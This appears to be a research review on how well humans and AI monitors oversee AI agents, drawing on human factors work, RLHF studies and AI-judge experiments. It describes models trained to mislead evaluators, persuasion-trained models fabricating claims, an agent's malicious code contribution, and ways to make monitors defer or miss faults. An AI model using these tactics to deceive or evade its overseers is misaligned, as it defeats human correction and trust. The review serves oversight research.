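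### Four conditions behind the older experiments

Most human factors experiments share four conditions:

1. The machine's errors do not depend on what the overseer can detect.
2. The machine's reliability is stable, or changes only when the experimenter changes it.
3. Somebody learns the truth soon afterwards.
4. The overseer could do the task, or would at least recognise a fault if she looked.

Norman Mackworth's clock test met all four conditions. For example, Mackworth knew when each double jump came, and anybody watching closely could see it. Advanced AI can break each condition, and the consequences depend on which one it breaks.

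When an AI is trained on its overseer's approvals, the errors that remain depend on which ones the overseer catches. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 errors a month. Half are easy to spot, and the programmer catches 90% of those. She catches 30% of the rest, so she misses 40 errors. The developer then trains the agent on her verdicts, and each kind of error becomes rarer in proportion to how often she caught it. That leaves five easy errors and 35 hard ones. She now catches only 15 of the 40, so her old detection rate of 60% greatly overstates how many she catches. The training has still helped, because she misses 25 errors instead of 40. But training does harm if the agent makes as many errors as before and hard ones replace the easy ones. If it made five easy errors and 95 hard ones, she would miss 67.

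Changes in an AI's reliability could make its overseers either less complacent or more so. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught more of an automated system's misses when its reliability kept changing, which suggests that an AI with changing reliability might keep its overseers alert. But those participants saw failures every few minutes. A programmer may have no sign that the latest update has made her AI agent worse at database code, so she may trust it as much as she trusted the last version.

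Misplaced trust gets worse when people can't find out whether a judgement was right. Programmers often discover a bug when a program crashes, but a wrong judgement about whether a new model is safe may go unnoticed until the model has done damage. Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback didn't learn to distrust even an assistant that was always wrong. Experimenters also need to know the right answers to score an overseer.

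If the overseer could not do the task herself, findings about attention still hold but explain fewer of her mistakes. A programmer who doesn't know that "/safedir_private" gets past the check will miss the flaw even when she is rested. Following a usually reliable AI is also a sensible policy for someone who can't check it. Telling her to be more careful will therefore help little, though she may still benefit from evidence she can assess, like the quotations in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study.

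### What training on approval did to evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear evidence that such training can make wrong answers more convincing to people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write programs. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

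The reward during training came from stand-ins for these evaluators. For the questions, one reward model imitated human judgements of similar answers and another imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. Programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training (%) | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before → after (%) |
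|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Programs | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

The models barely improved at either task, but people approved their work more often. In the worst case, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Inattention doesn't explain this, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards. But the faulty programs had become harder to read, often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and contained fewer of the mistakes people look for first. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, those models misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed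 reward was the cause.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions were never given the passage. The model in training was given so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could learn only to sound right. When they reran one of the three settings with a newer model and the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned more reward by getting worse at the task.

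Chandna and colleagues' own comparison doesn't fully support their claim that the missing text caused the misleading behaviour. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the misleading behaviour did not return. The newer model, or the instruction to reason before answering, must have mattered too. They also did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The programming result looks more reliable. About a third of those prompts lost some text, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the programming effect.

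In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. They argue that training software commonly cuts text, and that real raters have no time to check long documents either. The second point is a good one, because scalable oversight is about judges who can't check. But in that situation the AI has information the judge lacks, and nobody in this exchange tested that case, which matters most. In the original experiment neither had the information, and in the reruns either both had it or neither did.

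*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a later experiment in which models were rewarded only for how far they shifted a listener's belief. On one set of cases, with a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Models trained against a stubborn listener also used false information more consistently than those trained against a neutral one. Ordinary training does not reward persuasion alone, so these numbers are not a forecast of its effects. But they suggest that making overseers more sceptical, without giving them a better way to check claims, could teach an AI to invent more evidence.

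### Mistakes that reviewers of AI research might miss

In May 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applied the same worry to safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next AI is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The paper assumes that the research agents themselves are not scheming, and still gives four reasons to expect mistakes that human reviewers miss:

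1. Training on human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
2. Agents may make mistakes that people would not. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
3. Agents may rely on arguments that people can't evaluate, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts.
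4. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their mistakes may be more alike than those of different human researchers.

The body of the paper adds a fifth reason, which is that the volume of AI research could push reviewers to hurry. Here Bowkis and colleagues draw directly on human factors research, citing Kate Goddard's review of automation bias.

These reasons are not equally well supported. The first follows from how training works, and Wen and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence for it, though that evidence is disputed. The second could also work the other way, since a strange mistake may be easier to notice than a familiar one. The third is a forecast. Data from studies of AI judges support the fourth, and arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next agent is safe, and each would wrongly reach that conclusion half the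 time. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in a thousand times. If all ten instead rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, the risk is at least a hundred times higher.

Science normally corrects such errors over time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on this, because an organisation might deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

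They do consider some remedies that a human factors researcher would suggest: choosing and training judges, designing interfaces that make review easier, and structuring group discussion. They expect these to be insufficient because human judgement is "fundamentally limited". This expectation is plausible for work nobody can follow, but premature for work that people could check with better tools.

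People still catch some agents that try to deceive them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an outside maintainer refused an agent's malicious contribution to an open-source project.

### AI overseers that defer

If people are poor overseers, AI could do the job instead. Models don't get bored, and Anthropic's automated check caught dangerous commands as well late in a session as early on. So the decline in attention over a watch doesn't seem to carry over to AI monitors, but deference does.

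In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the full record of an agent's work and tools to inspect the result. One agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, and it passed the work. The researchers then added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work and found it incomplete. The judge confirmed the 200 rows again but failed the work.

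Across four judges and five sets of tasks, such notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. Even a remark from someone who admitted having "only skimmed" the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten. Following an expert isn't always a mistake, and the judges weren't told how often such notes were right. But three models, one of them also a judge, classified the reversals and found that the two Claude judges had usually reached the right conclusion in their own words before abandoning it. The airline pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning also had better evidence available.

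An AI auditor can defer to software as well as to experts. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked eleven model configurations to find security flaws in C and C++ functions. The code came with notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. A false assurance reported a missing safety check as present, and a false alarm reported an existing check as missing.

False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm sends the model to look for the check, which it then finds, whereas an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. When they asked one model to verify each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could usually have caught the false assurances, but during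 an audit it often didn't check them. The students in Linda Skitka's flight simulator similarly missed events when the aid gave them no reason to look.

Brown and colleagues found the opposite bias on four of their five sets of tasks, where judges were easier to persuade to fail good work than to pass bad work. The results may differ because some claims were more specific than others. A model can check a false alarm about one line of code by looking at that line, but it has nothing definite to refute when it is told only that the work is incomplete.

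Simple remedies had mixed results. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% of correct verdicts to 5%. It also cut helpful reversals, in which the note was right and the judge had been wrong, from 30% to 12%. Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims to verify, which raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions but made no significant difference on a second. Checking every claim in a separate step worked better, raising one model's detection from 54% to 66% on new functions, with a smaller and uncertain gain for another. Similarly, the word "Verify" on the screen did not help the people in Skitka's human factors experiment.

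A detailed account of an agent's work can also make an AI overseer too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's criteria or failed one. The models could always see the review that exposed the fault. Some recommendations came with a long account of how carefully the assistant had checked them.

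Overseers given long accounts still caught at least 99% of the faults on average. But they rejected 60% of correct recommendations when given a detailed account, up from 39% without one. Their sensitivity (d′) changed little, from 2.4 to 2.7, so they had mainly become more inclined to reject recommendations in general. The shift was concentrated in three of the five models. Labelling each review with its restaurant's name considerably reduced the wrong rejections, but in those three models they still rose with the length of the account. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a long account could hide a fault that is harder to see.

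### What the instructions leave out

People often fail to see what they are not looking for. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether AI models do the same. Each of 64 written radiology cases described a nodule and a separate, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models almost always reported the life-threatening finding when asked for all significant findings, but when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, four models reported it in only 8%, 9%, 48% and 53% of cases.

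A fair objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin answers that instructions narrow people's attention too. When asked whether a patient had melanoma, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity. This comparison is about behaviour, and the causes may differ between people and models. But whatever the cause, the danger is missing from the report the organisation relies on.

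More capable models did not reliably avoid the problem. In a smaller test, GPT-5 never mentioned the danger when the request was about the nodule, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83–96% of cases. The best remedy was to have a second model look for anything important the first had left out. It caught every omission in 24 cases and raised three false alerts in 24 cases without a danger. The samples were small, two of the models under test also scored the answers, and the cases were not records of an agent's actions. Still, a company that tells its monitor to watch for deleted files and leaked passwords should not assume the monitor will mention anything else.

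### Errors that models share

A second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. This suggests using a monitor from a different company, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two results come from different tasks, multiple-choice questions and preference judgements, so a different provider may help with some tasks and not others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

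The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an average error correlation of 0.21, which sounds low. A standard formula for averaging correlated votes gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Adding judges with the same correlation would never bring the total to five, because the limit is 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

Human reviewers aren't fully independent of AI either. In Anthropic's experiment, testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the automated check. A useful study would compare people and models as second reviewers by measuring how much each catches that the first monitor missed.

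### Where people remain

Even if AI does most of the watching, somebody has to decide what it should watch for, deal with the cases it can't settle, and find out whether the oversight is working. Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar in research, with people at first setting the targets and assembling the safety assessments, and later mostly evaluating what agents produce and deciding where to put resources, much as a funding body does.

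People can write rules in advance and without hurry, so tiredness matters less. The main risk is that they leave something out. Shin's results suggest pairing a monitor that follows specific rules with one that can look for any problem.

The problem of rare faults returns when an AI overseer escalates the work it rejects to a person. Suppose it reviews 1,000 pieces of work, of which ten are flawed. If it catches all ten and wrongly rejects 39% of the sound work, as Chen and colleagues' overseers did without an account, the person receives 396 cases, of which one in 40 is flawed. If it wrongly rejects 60%, she receives 604, of which only one in 60 is flawed. She could easily fall into the habit of overruling the AI. If each case also arrives with the AI's verdict and reasoning, she may follow the AI when it is wrong, as people did in DeepMind's study. It would be safer to show her the evidence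 before the verdict and reasoning.

Auditing a monitor is harder still, because its most serious mistakes are among the actions it allowed. If a monitor has passed 10,000 actions and two are dangerous, an auditor who reads a random 500 has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of them. Planting known faults would give her more cases on which to measure the monitor.

### Which findings apply to which job

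The table below shows whether the main findings about people transfer to AI in each of an overseer's three jobs: rating finished work, approving actions and monitoring a running agent. "Transfers" means tests with people and AI found much the same thing. "With changes" means there is some evidence, but AI alters the size of the effect, its cause or the remedy. "Untested" means nobody appears to have tested the finding directly in that job with AI.

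The evidence is strongest for rating. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. Almost nothing is known about monitoring.

| Finding | Rating | Approving | Monitoring | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People follow wrong advice | Transfers | With changes | Untested | Recchia and colleagues found it with answers; Anthropic's testers approved most planted commands, but perhaps not out of trust |
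| People miss what an aid does not flag | Untested | Untested | Untested | Most tests with AI give people wrong advice, not silence |
| Explanations make people accept wrong answers | Transfers | Untested | Untested | Kim and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both found it |
| Feedback teaches people when to distrust a machine | With changes | Untested | Untested | It works only where somebody knows the truth |
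| Steady reliability makes people check less | With changes | Untested | Untested | Without feedback, an assistant's record made no reliable difference |
| Making people think first reduces over-reliance | With changes | With changes | Untested | It helped people review plans, but did not protect Recchia and colleagues' participants |
| Detection falls during a session | Untested | With changes | Untested | Anthropic found a decline, but most testers failed from the start |
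| People miss more faults when faults are rare | Untested | Untested | Untested | Experiments have not varied how often an agent's faults occur |
| Supervisors lose track of the work | Untested | Untested | With changes | Developers report it, but they can often pause an agent to catch up |
| Unused skills fade | Untested | Untested | Untested | The colonoscopy study is the nearest evidence |

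## Why did the two fields stay apart, and what has it cost?

The two fields stayed apart mainly because their researchers trained and published in different places and had little to gain from working across fields. The expense of experiments with people was a smaller factor. The separation probably delayed some useful experiments and may have left users of coding agents relying on a weak safeguard, but there is little evidence that it caused harm.

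### Separate training and separate venues

Research on the isolation of AI safety mostly compares the field with AI ethics or academic computer science, so the evidence about its separation from human factors is indirect. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2023) describes people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning that they share values and ways of producing knowledge. Online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions hold the community together. In a talk summarised in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), Ahmed added that the community has its own terminology and source texts. The AI Alignment Forum, where moderators decide who is expert enough to post, substitutes for a journal.

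The training that machine learning reviewers and forum readers share seems to have kept the fields apart more than where alignment researchers publish. Forums might still play a part, because comments there come from people who already read the forum, whereas a journal editor might send a paper on monitoring AI agents to a reviewer who knows Norman Mackworth's work on vigilance. But if forums were the main cause, papers that had been through conference review should show more contact with research on people. In Silva and Oduro's sample of such papers, only 1.1% of those on safety included a human study, probably because machine learning reviewers know the vigilance literature no better than forum readers do.

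The neglect of human factors needs no special explanation, because much closer fields have also ignored each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that researchers in natural language processing, who study the same language models, complain that newcomers to interpretability "rediscover" existing methods. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classified 95.4% of papers on AI safety and AI ethics as not engaging in any depth with the other field.

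The neglect was probably mutual. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A human factors researcher had little to gain professionally from experiments about an AI that did not yet exist. According to Krueger, AI safety researchers outside universities say they don't publish in machine learning venues because they are too busy, they don't know how to write such papers, and everyone they want to talk to already works with them. People who believe the last of these reasons are unlikely to look for human factors research, such as a 1993 paper on complacency in a flight simulator.

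Researchers' training isn't a complete barrier. In *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) introduces herself as a cognitive scientist on Google DeepMind's safety team who once studied how people learn to exploit loopholes. She later co-led the team's fact-checking experiments. OpenAI set out to hire social scientists in 2019, and by 2020 its debates between people had exposed two flaws in the debate method. In both cases, the missing experiments began once people with the right training were involved. This supports training as an explanation, although a company that hires psychologists presumably already wants experiments with people.

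Some outsiders found OpenAI's invitation unappealing. In *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, a forum discussion from the time, a social scientist objected that the agenda was really cognitive science, and another commenter found its tone slightly patronising, as if it told outsiders how they were "allowed to help". A third doubted that debates between people could reveal the best rules for debates between AIs, whose strengths will differ from ours. A few comments don't show what a whole profession thought, but the third commenter gave a respectable scientific reason to wait for better AI.

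### Money, time and access

AI safety researchers often say that ordinary academic research is too slow for them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Experiments with people take even longer, because somebody has to recruit, train and pay the participants.

The sums are small for a large company, however. For DeepMind's fact-checking programme, Jain and colleagues sought 800 hours of rating in the first round and 3,200 in the last. The experiment with ten groups used about 1,850 hours, and a follow-up used 375. At an assumed $20 an hour, these roughly 6,200 hours would cost about $125,000, excluding pay for the researchers and for the experts who supplied the reference verdicts. Transformer puts the computing cost of training a leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions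 of dollars, more than a thousand times the cost of the ratings.

Some of these studies are also quick. The ten groups did their work in three days, and Mackworth's observers sat at the clock for two hours. An alignment researcher could find out within a week whether raters get worse over an afternoon. Time better explains the lack of studies on lost skill, because it takes at least a year to find out what a year of supervising agents does to a programmer.

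Model judges are probably a bigger reason. They cost far less than people and answer in minutes, so a researcher with a deadline tends to use them even when she can afford participants.

Companies also keep most of their reward models private, as Nathan Lambert of the research institute AI2 has pointed out, and money won't remove that obstacle for outsiders. At the workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, Lambert listed assumptions behind RLHF, including that people's preferences stay the same over time and in different contexts. A rater who grows tired violates this assumption, but researchers without access to the reward models can't easily check how much that matters.

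### Different words for the same problem

Researchers in the two traditions often describe the same problem in different terms:

| Problem | Term in human factors or HCI | Term in alignment or machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which cases go to a person and which to a machine | Function allocation | Hybridisation, learning to defer |
| People pay less attention to repeated requests | Habituation | Approval fatigue |
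| A person has to check a better decision-maker | The monitor's "impossible task" (Bainbridge) | Scalable oversight |

Differences in jargon make earlier work harder to find. Even a friendly reader of DeepMind's research asked the team on the Alignment Forum for more translation between the two sets of jargon. The reader missed the phrase "active learning", the machine learning term for choosing which examples people should label.

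Differences in vocabulary are a weak explanation for the divide, though. Both fields use "trust" and "over-reliance", and Shah and colleagues found the classic papers on trust in automation when they needed them. The different terms may also be a result of the separation, since people who don't read each other's work invent their own.

### Should human judges be made more accurate at all?

Some alignment researchers have a principled reason not to invest in better human judges. DeepMind researchers claimed that people will have to stay involved in oversight, partly because people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human values. A critic on the Alignment Forum disagreed, pointing out that people's introspection and stated preferences are unreliable.

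Bridgers, replying for the team, granted that people can be wrong about what their values imply in a particular case, especially under time pressure, and that the word "accuracy" may have been misleading. She meant that people are the source of information about human values. In her view, if nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions for thinking it over, the action is not in line with human values. She suggested better ways to consult people than asking for quick preferences. For example, a carefully chosen group might discuss a series of questions, and an AI could turn their answers into a draft constitution, a list of principles for AI to follow. The group would then criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted their earlier answers.

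The critic agreed that people are the source but still rejected the plan of making them more accurate. People are inconsistent even in calm conditions, and their conclusions shift with what they happen to have read and how an argument is framed, so it is unclear what they would be more accurate about. Snap judgements may also be an important part of being human, in which case training them away would be a loss. The critic thought AI should instead learn a notion of human values that is robust to human inconsistency and disagreement. The critic also argued that a good enough AI could predict what a committee of reviewers would say, so the committee would not need to meet, and that a real committee would be easier to manipulate.

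This objection is strong when the question is about values, but much of oversight is about facts. Whether a path in "/safedir_private" gets past the programmer's check does not depend on what she has read. In such cases it is clear what making her more accurate means, and researchers can measure it.

The critic's approach would need some of the same research. If real reviewers approve a dangerous command because they have already approved fifty harmless ones, an accurately predicted committee will approve it too. The AI would have to predict what reviewers would say when rested, informed and paying attention, and somebody would need to know how much each of those conditions changes their answers. Learning values in a way that allows for human inconsistency also requires data on when and how people are inconsistent.

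This disagreement also can't explain much of the history. Irving and Askell argued the opposite in 2019, and developers who doubt human judgement have kept using it.

### What HCI offered, and what it lacked

In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who has worked in HCI, discussed the field's criticism of alignment. Many HCI researchers felt that machine learning researchers were reinventing their work and treating human values as if everyone shared them. One HCI paper quoted in the comments suggests that the word "alignment" may not be needed.

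Hullman thought HCI could help a good deal, but not in the way machine learning researchers wanted. They have narrow problems, such as how to lay out a comparison between two answers, which they can often solve themselves. HCI is good at finding out what people need before anyone decides what to build. She compared this to hiring a statistician to apply some technique to your data and being told you should have collected different data.

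She saw little incentive for machine learning researchers to take this up, because the collaboration would be slow and their own field was moving fast. She therefore thought it was up to HCI researchers to learn machine learning well enough to publish in its venues. That is realistic advice for anyone who wants influence in another field, but a company that depends on human reviewers is still responsible for finding out how well they review.

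The criticism Hullman describes, from HCI researchers, was mostly about whose values count and what users need. Alignment researchers could have accepted all of it and still learned nothing about rare targets or complacency. For designing rating tasks, Hullman herself recommended psychophysics, the study of how people's judgements depend on what they are shown. Its questions, such as how many items to give a rater, how to allow for lapses, and how one trial affects the next, are close to those vigilance researchers ask.

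One commenter on the post asked how a better interface would help if an AI can manipulate people to get what it wants. Hullman answered that HCI covers much more than the interface. DeepMind's experiment suggests another answer, which is that a design can limit what an AI can show its judge. The most useful display in that experiment showed people search results and verified quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. A deceptive AI could still choose misleading evidence.

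Alignment researchers also had reasons to doubt that the older experiments applied to their problem:

- Many of the tasks were stylised. Jain and colleagues mention predicting people's incomes, predicting who will reoffend, and spotting fake reviews.
- The AI was often out of date or simulated. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate today's language models, and the AI advisers in the maze and meal experiments were simulated. Such an adviser makes errors exactly when the experimenter wants them, but it can't argue back.
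- The machines did not deceive anyone on purpose. The aid in Linda Skitka's flight simulator gave false instructions on a fixed schedule, whatever the students had learned to check. Research on phishing warnings comes closer, because there a human attacker is trying to get past the user.

These are good reasons to repeat the experiments with a capable, persuasive AI, and weak ones for leaving the question alone.

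### Did the separation change any decisions?

A mistake should be attributed to the separation only if researchers in the older fields already had the relevant finding, that finding would probably have changed a decision, and not knowing it caused a problem or a delay. The table applies these three tests to four practices.

| Practice | Was the finding available? | Would it have changed a decision? | Is there evidence of harm or delay? |
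|---|---|---|---|
| Asking permission for each action | Yes | Perhaps | Some signs of harm |
| Testing judges on an AI that is wrong half the time | Yes | Probably, by adding a second test | Probable delay |
| Testing raters in a single session | Yes, but HCI researchers often did the same | Probably | None known outside experiments |
| Relying on reviewers without measuring them | Yes | Unclear | One lapse that a planted test could have caught |

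**Permission requests.** Studies of how people stop heeding repeated warnings were available by 2015, well before coding agents. Anthropic also knew about the effect, since its engineers were writing about approval fatigue before the company measured it. Part of the problem was that it lacked good alternatives to permission requests. A sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach, is safe, but Anthropic says someone has to configure it for each new capability. An automated check needs an AI that can recognise dangerous commands. Human factors researchers could not have supplied that AI, but they might have persuaded the company to plant test commands earlier or put more work into the sandbox.

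The evidence of harm is indirect. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. One customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because fatigue with requests was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. For these people, the requests had undermined the protection they were meant to provide. No one knows how many would have kept some protection if the first version had made fewer requests.

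Knowing about a finding may also change less than researchers hope. Rohin Shah leads DeepMind's work on the safety of highly capable AI. According to a summary of his December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he thinks putting safety work into practice inside a company with competing demands is a bigger challenge than deciding what work to do. If he is right, a company whose staff knew the research on habituation well might still have shipped the same requests.

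By 1999, human factors experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues and by Skitka and colleagues had measured how people supervise a machine that is usually right. The debate studies of 2022 to 2024 mostly used advisers who were right half the time. One practical reason was that this takes fewer questions. To see how judges handle 50 wrong answers, a researcher needs about 100 questions if the AI is right half the time, 500 if it is right 90% of the time, and 5,000 if it is right 99% of the time.

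The case that the separation caused a delay is strongest for a second experiment with a more reliable AI, which a human factors colleague would probably have asked for. Alignment researchers could think of the design by themselves, since Bowman and colleagues paired people with a model giving its own answers in 2022. But no one looked closely at whether people notice the errors of a usually reliable model until Recchia and colleagues, whose preprint appeared in 2025. The delay of about three years may have harmed nobody, because there is no documented case of a leading company using debate in production.

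**Single-session studies.** It is well known that people change with practice, but Jain and colleagues complain that earlier research on AI assistance relied on single-session designs. Much of that research was by HCI researchers, so closer contact with HCI might simply have passed the habit on to alignment researchers. Practice mattered in DeepMind's own programme, where assistance that had helped new raters no longer helped practised ones. A company that had relied on the earlier result would have paid for an assistant with little or no benefit, but there is no public example of this happening.

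Developers now publish risk reports to argue that a model is safe enough to use, and some of these arguments depend on people noticing problems. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model could not carry out complex sabotage without leaving clear evidence, and that if it tried, it would "fail visibly often enough for us to notice" the pattern. The argument does not include a figure for how often staff notice visible failures.

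How much the missing number matters depends on how often the model tries. Suppose staff notice each attempt with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that they notice at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Anthropic's later experiment with permission requests gives illustrative values for q, the chance of noticing a single attempt, though noticing sabotage is a different task. If q is 17%, as it was for testers early in a session, staff have a 98% chance of noticing at least one of 20 attempts. If q is 5%, as it was after 50 requests, the chance is 64%. So even with poor reviewers, the argument holds up fairly well for a model that keeps trying, but not for one that acts once. Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence was less reassuring about one-off actions. The argument also weakens if staff miss the same kind of sabotage every time.

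A human detection rate would probably not have changed that report's conclusion, which also rested on the model's limited abilities and its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic described the report as a pilot and said its safety policy did not yet depend on it. Human detection rates will matter more as models get better at hiding what they do.

It would take a full review of the risk reports from 2025 and 2026 to say whether any of them gives a rate for how often human reviewers detect problems. A company may also have measured this without publishing it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence. Anthropic tests some of its safeguards by attacking them. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, includes a section on red-teaming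 its monitoring of reinforcement learning. The same approach would work for testing human reviewers.

People still make some important decisions in these systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that some high-risk training environments will stay paused until people have reviewed them manually. The protection this gives depends on how many problems the reviewers find.

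Reviewers also can't find what never reaches them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of flagged material, none of which was reviewed. Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. If Anthropic had regularly sent a planted message through the contractors' channel and checked that a reviewer received it, it would have found the fault quickly. But an ordinary engineering test could have found this software fault just as well, so it is hard to blame on ignorance of human factors.

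### What the separation may have gained

Alignment researchers also produced methods that human factors researchers had not, such as debate, in which two machines expose each other's false claims to a person. Debate came from complexity theory and the psychology of reasoning. Human factors researchers had built better displays, alarms and training.

Automated monitors work on a scale that human reviewers could not match, however good their working conditions. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet during tests or training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 working years to review the flagged transcripts and about 4,000 to review the full set. People still mattered, because an earlier search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which staff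 found while preparing material for METR.

Language models made automated monitors possible, and anyone who had read Bainbridge or Mackworth would have had more reason to build them. Alignment research's isolation from human factors therefore probably doesn't deserve credit for them.

It is harder to tell whether the separation helped or hurt research on debate. Writing about safety and ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that separate communities can follow parallel lines of inquiry without a forced synthesis diluting either. A human factors reviewer in 2018 might have dismissed debate as asking too much of a tired judge, but might also have suggested testing it on people straight away, and so exposed the problem of ambiguous language a year or two earlier.

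Later events can't tell us which is more likely. The fields came into closer contact just as language models became good enough to argue with people, and either change could have produced the recent experiments. DeepMind's fact-checking study needed both a psychologist's design and an AI that could search the web and quote its sources. No such AI existed when OpenAI asked social scientists for help in 2019.
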